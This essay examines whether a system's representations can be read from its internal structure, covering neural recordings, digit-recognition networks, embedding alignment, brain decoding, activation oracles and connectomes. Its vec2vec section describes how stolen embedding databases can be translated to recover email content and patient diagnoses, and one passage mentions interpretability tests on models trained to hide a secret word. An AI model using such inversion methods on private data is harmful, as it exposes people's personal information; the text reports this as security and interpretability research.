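Rubin and colleagues labelled the clusters by sorting the behavioural data by cluster. A and E corresponded to drinking at the left and right ends of the track, B and D to turning round at each end, and the two forms of C to running in opposite directions. Because the structure is symmetrical, they also had to decide which end of each line was the left of the track. They chose the direction that gave the smaller error when compared with the mouse's actual position. They could then reconstruct the mouse's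 position accurately from the activity. The choice of direction does not explain this accuracy, because the real data did much better than scrambled data given the same choice.

The method was also useful where the researchers did not know what to look for. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, both ends of the track produced the same states, and the cycle of states occurred twice in each round trip. While the mice ran, the activity again lay along a line. Rubin and colleagues found that position on this line corresponded to how far a mouse had come since the start of its run, in either direction, which they called the trajectory phase. Trajectory phase explained 67% of the variance, more than the two alternatives they tested, time since the start (48%) and a combination of speed and acceleration (40%). The recordings alone revealed the line, but the researchers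 needed measurements of behaviour to identify what it represented.

### The ring that represents direction

Some cells in a mouse's brain fire when its head points in a particular direction. Rubin and colleagues applied their method to existing recordings of these cells in two mice and found that the activity formed a ring, both when the mice were awake and during REM sleep, when the head was still. Using only the activity from sleep, they worked out how each cell's firing varied around the ring, and could then track which way a mouse was facing when it was awake. This is strong evidence that a representation's structure can persist without the behaviour it normally accompanies.

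But they could follow the mouse's direction only up to a rotation and a reflection. As with the track, they chose the rotation and reflection by comparing the ring with the mouse's actual movements. Without that comparison, the ring might have shown that the mouse had made a quarter turn, but not whether it was to the left or right, or which way the mouse was facing at the start.

The direction a cell stands for depends partly on where visible landmarks are, so someone who saw only the ring could not tell which direction that is. In *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024) moved a visible landmark around a mouse, and the cells' preferred directions rotated with it. A cell that had fired when the mouse faced one wall now fired when it faced another, while the cells kept their positions relative to one another.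 This counts against the idea that better recordings might reveal a mark on the ring for north.

Rubin and colleagues also used one mouse to interpret another. They found the same shapes in different animals, matched each state in the first mouse with the corresponding state in the second, and assumed that both meant the same. This let them infer the first mouse's position or head direction from behaviour they had observed only in the second. They describe this as exporting the meaning of the states from one mouse to another, "up to the symmetry of the internal structure", and warn that it might fail if the animals approached a more complicated task in different ways.

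Structure alone could also fail to single out one interpretation if the animals were doing different tasks. Grid cells fire in a regular pattern of triangles as an animal crosses a room, and other researchers have found similar patterns in tasks unrelated to moving through a room. Rubin and colleagues predict that the cells' activity would have the shape of a doughnut's surface in both cases. If they are right, someone who found this shape would know something about the computation but not whether the animal was tracking its position.

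### Reading digits from connections

The strongest experimental support for reading content from structure comes from Lässig's tests of image-recognition networks. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation, I, once someone knows the representation, R. The ambiguity is about 3.3 bits if ten interpretations are equally likely, and zero if only one is possible.

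The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each had 784 inputs, one for every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture, then two layers of 50 units and ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig trained some networks in the standard way and others with dropout, randomly switching off a fifth of the units in the middle layers during training. Both kinds recognised digits about equally well.

Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to identify them in four steps:

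1. List the 50 connection weights that lead into each output neuron.
2. Calculate how similar each neuron's list is to every other neuron's, which gives a ten-by-ten table.
3. Average the tables from five other networks whose output neurons are in a known order. This is the reference.
4. Try all 10! = 3,628,800 orders of the shuffled neurons and choose the one whose table is closest to the reference.

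This identified every output neuron correctly in the networks trained with dropout, and 38% of them in the ordinary networks. Guessing would get 10% right. In the dropout networks, the correct order matched the reference much better than any other. In the ordinary ones, many wrong orders matched almost as well, so near-symmetry is a problem in practice. The two sets of networks differed this much in how easily they could be read even though they did the same task and performed nearly equally well.

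Symmetry also explains why the method did no better than chance when Lässig used only two neurons, since the first neuron is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. With more neurons, its advantage over guessing steadily increased. This is the best evidence that richer structures leave fewer interpretations open, at least for ten digits and a reference from the same kind of network. However, the perfect score comes from only ten test networks, so it does not prove that the ambiguity is exactly zero.

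Lässig also trained a program to predict from the weights how far each input pixel was from the centre of the picture. For ordinary networks, its predictions accounted for about 84% of the variance in distance (R² = 0.844). The R² was 0.695 for dropout networks and about zero for untrained ones. Distance from the centre is only part of a pixel's position, though Lässig calls this decoding spatial position. Rotating or reflecting the picture leaves that distance unchanged, so the result does not show whether one could tell the top of the picture from the bottom using the weights.

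The main difficulty is that the reference came from networks whose outputs already had labels. If someone had swapped the names "3" and "7" in all five reference networks, the matching would have worked just as well, but it would have labelled every 3-neuron a 7-neuron. The structure shows which neurons in different networks correspond, but the names come from the person who labelled the reference.

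Lässig anticipates the objection that the method relies on an external decoder, like the program that turns a file of bits into a picture. Lässig replies that a picture format is an arbitrary convention, whereas the method finds a pattern that the networks already share, and reports that it still worked well when the reference and test networks had different numbers of hidden units. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the method invents the pattern, but it is less convincing as a way to distinguish networks from computer files. A program trained on enough labelled files could also learn to tell pictures from music by patterns in the bits, and those patterns would be just as real, even though they depend on a convention.

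Lässig admits that the experiments measure H(I|R, C) rather than H(I|R), where C is the context. The context includes the facts that the system is a neural network, that it was trained on pictures of digits, and that its outputs stand for the ten classes. Lässig hopes that a future decoder could infer the context as well. In a first step towards this, a program given only the output weights of a dropout network could tell with 99.8% accuracy whether the network had been trained on pictures of digits or of clothes. But Lässig had supplied those two options, and the program had been trained on labelled examples of both. A universal decoder would need labelled examples from a much wider range of systems. It might then interpret a new network without help, but it would still rely on what people had already found out about other networks.

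### How much the investigator must bring

A rich structure therefore fits very few interpretations only if the investigator already knows what sort of thing the states represent. In that case, an irregular structure may leave a single interpretation, and a symmetrical one may need only one or two anchors. Without that knowledge, the structure can still rule out many interpretations. For example, a ring is a poor match for positions on a straight track. But many things form a ring, and the structure alone isn't enough to determine which of them the states represent.

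Suppose an engineer finds a ring of 24 states in a device, and the device moves to the next state every hour. She could reasonably conclude that it tracks the time of day. She would not need to observe its behaviour in the world, because the ring and its timing are facts about the device itself. But she would be relying on her knowledge that a day has 24 hours and that people build clocks. To tell which state stands for midnight, she would need to compare the device with a clock she can already read.

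## Reading a system by comparing it with one already understood

An engineer may be able to interpret a device by comparing it with another whose states are already labelled. If both have the same, fairly irregular relational structure, she can match their states and copy the labels across. Rubin and colleagues did this with two mice, and Lässig did it with small image-recognition networks. The approach now works on much larger systems, and it is the most successful way of interpreting an unknown system without intervening in it or watching it act.

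### Translating between text models

An embedding model turns text into a vector, usually several hundred numbers long, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Companies keep databases of these vectors to search documents by meaning. But two models from different families give the same sentence completely different vectors.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a thief who stole such a database could read it without knowing which model had produced it. The thief knows that the documents are in English and can freely use another embedding model, but she doesn't have both models' vectors for any document. Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate the unknown model's vectors into the known model's vectors.

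An adapter first converts a vector into a common format. A shared network processes the result, and another adapter converts it into the second model's format. The program can also translate in the other direction. Nobody tells it the correct translation of anything, so its training relies on four requirements:

- Translated vectors should look like the target model's real ones. Separate networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the two apart while the translator learns to make this harder. Other discriminators do the same in the common format.
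- A vector that goes into the common format and straight back should return almost unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes into the other model's format and back. If F₁ translates one way and F₂ the other, training reduces the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², the squared distance between a vector x and its round-trip version.
- The similarities among translated vectors should fit the pattern in the target model's space.

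The first requirement is not enough by itself. A translator could send texts about cooking to the place where the target model puts texts about football, and the vectors as a whole might still look right. The last requirement makes this less likely, because texts about football should end up closer to texts about tennis than to texts about chemistry. For one pair of models, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly. It matched almost none when Jha and colleagues removed any one of three parts: the last requirement, the round trip between models, or the discriminators in the common format.

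They trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages, drawn from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they checked whether each translated vector was closer to the right text's vector than to any of 8,191 others. Five text models gave 20 pairs, counting each direction separately. Six of these pairs are weak evidence because they link three models built on the same earlier network, BERT, whose vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14 pairs, untranslated vectors did no better than guessing, but vec2vec was right 82% to 100% of the time.

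It did worse on material unlike its training data. Its accuracy for those 14 pairs ranged from 1% to 60% on medical records. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. The thief also needs a large database. For one pair, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model but only 1% with 10,000.

### What the stolen vectors reveal

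After translating the vectors, the thief can use tools made for the model she knows. Jha and colleagues applied a program that reconstructs text from vectors to 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pairs of models, another AI model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about 80% of the emails. The reconstructions were rough, and one turned an email about an expense report awaiting approval into a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". But others revealed names, dates and lunch orders.

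They also tried to identify diseases in patient records from a list of 2,673 descriptions. When the models came from different families, the program's ten best guesses included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records. With a single model's own vectors, which needed no translation, the figure was at least 76%. Translation therefore loses a good deal of information, but what remains could still harm a patient. Translation also preserved the meaning of some terms that never appeared in the translator's training data, such as "alveolar periostitis".

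### A simpler method

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced most of this machinery with a procedure that has a clear geometric interpretation:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters of similar texts.
2. For each model, make a table of how similar every cluster is to every other.
3. Pair the two sets of clusters so that the tables agree as closely as possible.
4. Repeat this 30 times, and describe each text by its similarity to all the matched clusters.
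5. Pair each text with the average of the 50 texts in the other space that have the most similar descriptions.
6. Find the rotation or reflection that best carries one space onto the other, then improve it by matching again.

Lässig also compared tables of similarities, but used labelled networks as the reference. Dar's method needs no labels to align the spaces. It matched 96% to 100% of texts correctly and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, it sometimes settled on a worse solution that was about 90% accurate. The success of a simple rotation suggests that these models arrange texts in nearly the same shape. However, both sets of sentences came from the same collection, so they covered similar topics in similar proportions, and a real thief might not have texts that match so closely.

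### Matching pictures with captions

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of aligning models of images with models of text. Their program, GeoWarP, also starts by matching clusters. It received photographs and captions, but never a photograph paired with its own caption.

They scored each method by the share of candidates it placed closer than the true match, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Across 21 pairs of vision and language models, GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223, while vec2vec was generally close to guessing. With 1,000 candidates, a score of 0.154 means about 154 would come before the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006, or fewer than one in 1,000. GeoWarP can therefore often find the right kind of scene but not the right picture. It also sorted small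 pictures into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with 47% average accuracy, against 10% for guessing.

The results were better when the two models' spaces were more alike, but the usual measures of similarity require matching pairs. Schnaus and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align. This is a serious problem for anyone examining an unknown machine, because the program produces its best match even when no good match exists.

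Jha and colleagues trained each vec2vec translator several times and kept the best version, because the training is unstable. This makes vec2vec less impressive, since one can't choose the best run without some known answers, as Schnaus and colleagues point out. When they tested vec2vec on text and averaged the runs, it scored 0.41, not much better than guessing. Their own method and Dar's do not have this weakness on text, where both made almost no errors.

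### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These methods owe much to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world. If the hypothesis were fully true, an investigator could use any capable network to interpret any other.

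Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. The overlap was larger for better language models.

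Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the data are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can appear, and deeper ones have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. When they estimated these effects by shuffling the pairs and corrected for them, most of the evidence for a shared overall arrangement disappeared, but the models still placed the same items close together. They named this weaker view after Aristotle.

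Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. A small collection may contain so few vehicles that a car has the same nearest neighbours in both models. In a collection of millions, its nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose in the vision model, but captions about the same make in the language model. The average overlap in the ten nearest neighbours was 13.5% with 1,024 items and 0.8% with 15 million. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The models seem to share broad categories but differ in the details. Koepke and colleagues compare them to animals whose senses give them different but overlapping worlds, such as a tick that responds to heat and a bat that uses echoes.

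The hypothesis still has defenders. Phillip Isola, who helped propose it, also worked on GeoWarP, which shows that even coarse agreement is enough to align some models without pairs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) tries to fit both views into one theory by proposing that the training procedure and objective decide which measures of similarity independently trained models will reliably satisfy. If so, success with one family of models may not carry over to another trained differently.

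Landau and Keren object on more philosophical grounds that agreement between models does not by itself show what either represents. If two networks each have a state that occurs both for dogs and for horses in poor light, their agreement does not solve the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren suggest that strengthening the hypothesis would require considering the tasks for which a system uses its representations.

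### The patient who imagined tennis

Neuroscientists interpret people's brains by a similar comparison. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, to scan a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a severe brain injury five months earlier. Patients with this diagnosis show no outward sign of awareness. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in movement, and imagining the walk activated areas involved in finding one's way. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* reports that her responses were indistinguishable from those of healthy volunteers.

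Owen and colleagues concluded that she was aware. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* mentions the possibility that her brain had instead responded automatically to what she heard. Later work makes this less plausible as a general explanation. In a follow-up study, four of 23 vegetative patients responded reliably to such instructions. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies* describes a patient who answered simple questions through mental imagery. An automatic reaction to the word "tennis" cannot explain a series of correct answers if someone has to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking around at home for "no".

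The scans contained much less information about what these patients were thinking. In Scientific American's *The Mechanics of Mind Reading*, a healthy volunteer who did the same task points out that imagining baseball instead would have gone unnoticed. Although the scanner only records, the experiments also relied on something close to behaviour, because the patients had to follow an instruction, though without moving.

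### Decoding stories from brain scans

Jerry Tang and colleagues recovered far more detail in 2023. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), they scanned three people who each listened to 16 hours of stories and built a separate decoder for each person.

The signal that fMRI measures rises and falls over about ten seconds, so a single image can reflect more than 20 words. The decoder deals with this by generating possible text and testing it. A language model generates several ways the story might continue. A second model, fitted to that person's earlier scans, predicts the brain activity each version would produce. The decoder keeps the versions that best match the actual scan and repeats the process.

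The decoder sometimes recovered exact words, but more often only the gist. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". People who read only the decoded text of a story could answer nine of 16 questions about it. The decoders could also describe silent films in general terms and identify which of five short stories a person was imagining.

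Decoding failed when Tang and colleagues used a decoder trained on one person to read another. It also failed when participants resisted by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2023, decoding a person's thoughts in this way therefore required many hours of her cooperation beforehand and her attention during the decoding.

Rainey (2024), in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, argues that the decoder labels brain states instead of recovering their meaning. The language model had been trained on other stories from the same radio programmes, so some of the fluent output came from patterns it had learned from them. Rainey is right that this training helped, but it can't explain all of the decoder's success, because the decoder had to choose among many plausible continuations and did much better than chance. A reliable label may also threaten privacy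 as much as a recovered meaning would.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the amount of decoder training needed for each person. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) tested decoders trained on other people and transferred to a new participant. GeoWarP can align different people's fMRI data without matching examples, with an average score of 0.033. This is much better than its results for pictures and captions, presumably because human brains have more in common with each other than pictures do with captions.

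Other groups measure the brain's electrical activity (EEG) or magnetic fields (MEG) from outside the head. These signals are fast enough to follow individual words. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used data from 723 people who read or heard five million words in three languages. Its system outperformed earlier methods and could decode words that were absent from its training data. It worked better with MEG than with EEG, and it kept improving with more data. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a 2026 study, argues that EEG may suit a more modest goal. Its system first recovers keywords and then has a language model build a sentence around them. Because the language model fills in the rest, it is even more important to check how much of the sentence came from the brain.

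### What counts as mind reading

Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, propose a definition that makes such disputes easier to judge. An experiment reads minds if it meets four conditions:

- It discovers something about the content of a person's mind.
- It does so by predicting some feature of the experiment, such as which picture the person saw.
- The person does not deliberately communicate in words or another agreed code during the test.
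- The program that makes the prediction receives only neural data.

This standard still allows researchers to use labels and ask people what they are thinking while training the program. By this standard, scientists were already reading minds in 2001, when they could tell from a brain scan whether someone was looking at a face or a house. The patient who answered questions through mental imagery does not count as a case of mind reading, because the answers were in an agreed code.

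Rathkopf and colleagues prefer to ask how well an experiment reads minds. One of their criteria is how much the experiment relies on background knowledge. A psychic who asks about someone with a common name may seem to know a client's thoughts, but she is using her knowledge of which names are common. A language model that can predict how stories usually go can help a decoder in a similar way.

A decoder can also be judged by how little the thoughts it reads depend on what the experimenter shows or asks. One that could track a person's thoughts as their mind wandered would be much more impressive than one that identifies pictures, but its results would be harder to check, because nobody else would know what the person had been thinking. Rathkopf and colleagues have no general solution to this problem.

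The neuroscientists Kendrick Kay and Thomas Naselaris give the example of a decoder that might correctly tell whether someone was watching an action film or a romantic comedy by using a brain area that responds only to how much movement is on the screen. The decoder would be right even though that area did not represent film genres. A decoder can therefore reveal what a person is watching without showing what a particular brain state means.

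### Models that describe activations

AI researchers have built decoders that describe a network's activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. For example, an investigator could ask what information the activations contain about the user or about the text the model is about to write. The oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it will interpret. Researchers train it on questions with known answers, such as questions about the text that produced the activations.

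Researchers can test an oracle on a model with a planted secret. For example, they might train a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, then check whether the oracle can name the word. This is a good test because the researchers know the answer and the oracle can't copy it from the model's output. Outside such tests, the oracle might be guessing. Activations usually contain traces of the text the model is reading, and a capable oracle could use them to guess what a model would probably be thinking.

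In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so it does not need questions with known answers. Vague or irrelevant descriptions should therefore do badly.

But an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the words have their usual meanings. Suppose the first model writes "left" whenever the activation represents right, and the second model reads "left" as right. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was wrong. Starting with models that already use English normally makes this less likely. An investigator could also change "left" to "right" in the description, put the rebuilt activation into the original network and see which way its answer changes. This would expose the swap, but it requires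 intervening on the network, so the method would no longer be passive.

### Where the labels come from

In all these cases, someone had already connected the known system to the world, and the two systems had a good deal in common.

| What the investigator wants to read | What it is compared with | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen text vectors | An embedding model that the thief can use | English and many of the same topics |
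| A vision model | A language model | Pictures and descriptions of similar scenes |
| An unresponsive patient's scan | Scans of healthy volunteers | Human brains and a common language |
| A new scan of a listener | The same listener's earlier scans | One brain and a similar kind of story |
| A model's activations | A language model that describes them | Human text and often the same starting weights |

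The thief has an anchor because she can enter "expense report" into her own model and see which vector it produces. If she had two stolen databases and no working model, vec2vec might align them perfectly, but she would still not know what any vector meant.

An anchor taken from a similar system can also be wrong. Suppose the stolen database came from Twin Earth, where people write the same sentences about XYZ that we write about H2O. Its vectors would have the same structure as ours, so the thief would translate them into vectors for texts about H2O. None of the training requirements would reveal the mistake. The comparison would correctly show how people on Twin Earth use their word "water", but it would wrongly imply that the word refers to H2O.

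A harder case is a network trained by an unfamiliar method to control events in a simulated world quite unlike ours. It has never processed human language or pictures of anything we know. If an investigator used an alignment program to compare its states with those of a language model, the program would still find a best match. She could run it several times from different starting points and distrust the result if the matches disagreed. But agreement would show only that one match fits better than the others, which can happen even if the two systems represent entirely different things.

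She might still recognise some mathematical structure, such as a regular cycle of states. She would then be comparing the system with mathematics instead of a known system, but she could not learn from this what went through the cycle.

Today's language models are much less alien than this, because they learn from human writing. Comparison should work well for the concepts they share with people. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models may also have concepts that people lack, and the risk is greater for those. A method limited to human terms would describe a state representing such a concept by the nearest human one, and the description might sound sensible. A natural language autoencoder could at least help reveal the error, because a description that left out much of the state's content would probably not be enough to rebuild the activation.

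## Does a complete description of the mechanism contain the behaviour?

An engineer who has all of a network's weights can work out what it would do without watching anyone use it. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that the weights, together with the network's architecture, fully specify its behaviour on all possible inputs. Atkinson offers this as a reason to study weights as well as activations, but it also suggests an argument against the need to observe a system in the world:

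1. A network's architecture and weights determine its output for every possible input.
2. Someone who has them can therefore calculate its output for any input.
3. A system's behaviour in an environment consists of its outputs for the inputs it receives there.
4. So someone who has the architecture and weights can calculate the system's behaviour in any environment, and watching it adds nothing.

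Premise 1 is true of ordinary artificial networks, although language models usually pick each token (piece of text) partly at random, so their weights determine only the probability of each token. Premise 2 is true in principle, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different passages of 100 tokens, so an investigator has to choose which ones to try.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the description leaves out which inputs the system receives in a given environment. It also leaves out what produces the inputs and what the outputs do. Suppose the world is in state w, the sensors turn this into a signal g(w), and the network turns the signal into an output f(g(w)). The output then changes the world:

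new w = h(w, f(g(w)))

The architecture and weights give the investigator f. She also needs g, h and the starting state of the world.

For example, a simple network might compute f(s) = 20 − s, where s is a room's temperature. In one building, the output sets the power of a heater. At 18 degrees the output is 2, and the heater warms the room towards 20. In another building, the same network's output sets the power of a cooler. At 18 degrees the output is again 2, but the room cools to 17, the output rises to 3, and the room gets colder still. The network has the same weights in both buildings, but it stabilises the temperature only in the first.

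One can repair the argument by adding the sensors, motors and surroundings to the description. Beer explained his simulated agent this way, using equations for its body and the falling object as well as its network. But the investigator is then using more than the system's internal states. The repaired argument still shows that she may not have to watch the system, since she could learn from an installation plan whether the output goes to a heater or a cooler.

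### Dennett's two black boxes

Even someone who can calculate every output may not see what the outputs have in common. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) describes two imaginary boxes joined by a wire. Pressing button *a* on box A makes a red light flash on box B, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Box B also has an amber light, which never flashes in a few billion trials.

The scientists open the boxes and trace the circuits. In the version retold in jacktlab's *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, they find that each press sends a 10,000-bit string along the wire, and that the string varies from press to press. They can calculate which light any string will produce, but they can't find anything that the strings for red have in common and the strings for green lack.

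The scientists learn the answer from the people who built the boxes. Each box contains a large store of facts about the world. Button *a* makes box A send a statement that is true according to its store, and button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B compares the statement with its own store and flashes red for true or green for false. They can now explain why so many different strings have the same effect. They can also see that the pattern would break down if someone updated the facts in only one box, because button *a* would then sometimes produce a green light.

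The story doesn't prove that the circuits could never have revealed this. The facts are stored in the boxes, and a scientist who suspected that the strings were sentences might have broken the code. But she would have needed to know a lot about the world to recognise the decoded sentences as true. Watching the boxes for longer wouldn't have helped, since billions of trials had already established the pattern without explaining it. The circuits have one advantage over the trials, because they determine which strings would make the amber light flash.

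### What the game chip's wiring left out

Using only its wiring diagram, a simulator can fully reproduce the chip that Jonas and Kording studied and start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The instructions for each game come from a cartridge, and the chip reads them from memory as it runs. A perfect description of the chip therefore specifies what it would do with the instructions for *Donkey Kong*, but does not include those instructions.

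Engineers know how the chip is organised. It fetches an instruction, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. Small stores called registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would recover any of this hierarchy.

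In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording did not recover how the chip processes information by removing single transistors, matching transistors to the brightness of the screen or summarising the chip's activity in six signals. Their other analyses found real patterns but also failed to recover it.

| Analysis | What it found | Why this was not enough |
|---|---|---|
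| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that included transistors for holding data and for controlling registers | It did not show how the groups work together to carry out an instruction |
| Comparing the activity of many transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Brains show the same pattern, and it does not reveal what the coordination is for |
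| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in one game |

Jonas and Kording think that someone might find an adder by looking for one, if she understood binary numbers and could control the inputs and outputs of a small region. She would then be testing an idea she already had. They also discuss a standard for understanding part of a system, which is to describe its inputs, outputs and what it does between them accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. This standard is demanding for a brain, but an engineer could meet it for the chip by copying a group of transistors exactly,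 without realising that they add.

### What the worm's and the fly's wiring have predicted

A connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them, is far from a complete description of the mechanism. Liu (2026) notes in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that it does not show how excitable each type of cell is, how strong each contact is or how fast connections change with learning. Poor predictions from a connectome therefore don't count against premise 1, which is about complete descriptions.

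Studies using the wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* have had mixed results. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions an analysis of the worm's wiring that "rediscovered" several circuits, which researchers could recognise because they already knew them. Other researchers have built models of the whole worm brain that follow its anatomy, but fitted them to recordings of neural activity. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads through the worm. One reason is that its neurons also send chemical signals outside their direct connections.

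Shiu and colleagues did much better with the fruit fly. They simulated about 127,400 neurons, treating each as the same simple unit that fires when its input reaches a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only number they had to adjust was the effect of a single synapse.

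To simulate a fly tasting sugar, the researchers activated the neurons that earlier work had identified as sugar sensors. A motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths. The researchers also activated 106 types of cell one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did in living flies. So did four of the 95 types that it predicted would not. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right for about 87%.

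The model made a more impressive prediction about a group of taste neurons that scientists thought attracted flies to weak salt. It predicted that activating these neurons would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis to sugar, and experiments confirmed this. Nobody needed to observe the behaviour first to make the prediction. But scientists still don't know exactly which substances activate these neurons, and they can't find out from the simulation, because it starts with neurons that are already active.

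Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were consistent with their experiments, or 84% excluding the test of 106 cell types. Some of the errors probably occur because neurons in the model are silent until something excites them. The model therefore can't represent a cell that works by quieting another cell that is already inhibiting a third.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, using the measured connections and leaving 734 parameters unknown. They then trained 50 copies of the model to detect motion in films, without using any recordings from flies. Taken together, the copies correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and which well-studied cells detect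 motion.

The wiring alone was not enough to predict all of the cells' responses. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave the model's unknown parameters random values instead of training them, it still predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well, but predicted their preferred direction of motion poorly. Even after training, some copies of the model got the direction wrong for a type of cell that responds to upward motion in real flies, making it respond to downward motion instead. The average error on the task was 5.297 for copies with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with the opposite one, so performance hardly distinguished them. Measuring this one type of cell in a fly would show which copies to keep, and those copies are also right about two other types.

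Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have studied this problem in theory. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes the general result that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but recording a small subset of the neurons can show which one is right. This is encouraging for neuroscientists, who can't yet record every cell in a large brain.

*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) comes closer to reading function directly from structure. Seung used the fly's visual wiring to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and represent the local orientation of what the fly sees. But his prediction relied on knowing that the cells belonged to the visual system. Without that knowledge, the same pattern of connections might have suggested orientation in some other kind of map.

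In work from 2026, Liu is more cautious about how much the wiring contributes. Liu simulated the part of the fly's brain that learns to associate smells with reward or punishment, and compared the real wiring with a version in which some cells had exchanged their output connections. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher, on a scale where 1 is perfect memory, when Liu chose the best values of the unmeasured properties for each version separately, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only values that fit independent measurements. With the mixture of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Because flies do learn, Liu attributes this failure to the model rather than to the fly's wiring. Other results held whatever values Liu chose. For instance, the circuit that tracks the direction of a fly's head needed its real wiring to maintain a steady signal.

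*FlyHack* (2026) tests conclusions drawn from Lappalainen and colleagues' model, and Liu reports that those conclusions depend on which trained copy of the model and which intervention a researcher uses. The published materials for *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) include a map linking neurons to positions on the retina and the programs used for training, although the title seems to imply that no outside facts are needed.

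All these models relied on facts that are not in the wiring diagram.

| Study | Facts supplied about senses, tasks or activity | What the wiring helped to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Which neurons detect tastes or touch, and which ones start feeding or grooming | Which other neurons take part, and how tastes interact |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Which cells receive light, and that the circuit detects motion | How each type of cell responds to light and motion |
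| Seung | That the cells belong to the visual system | Which cells represent orientation |
| Liu | Which cells carry smells, reward and punishment, and which cells are active | Whether the real wiring helps with learning |

### Reading weights without running the network

A neural network's file contains every weight, so AI researchers don't have the biologists' problem of missing measurements. Atkinson tried to train one network to interpret the weights of others. He first trained 60,000 small networks, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of picture, such as a particular breed of dog. The interpreting network had to name the kind from the weights alone. Its first answer was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

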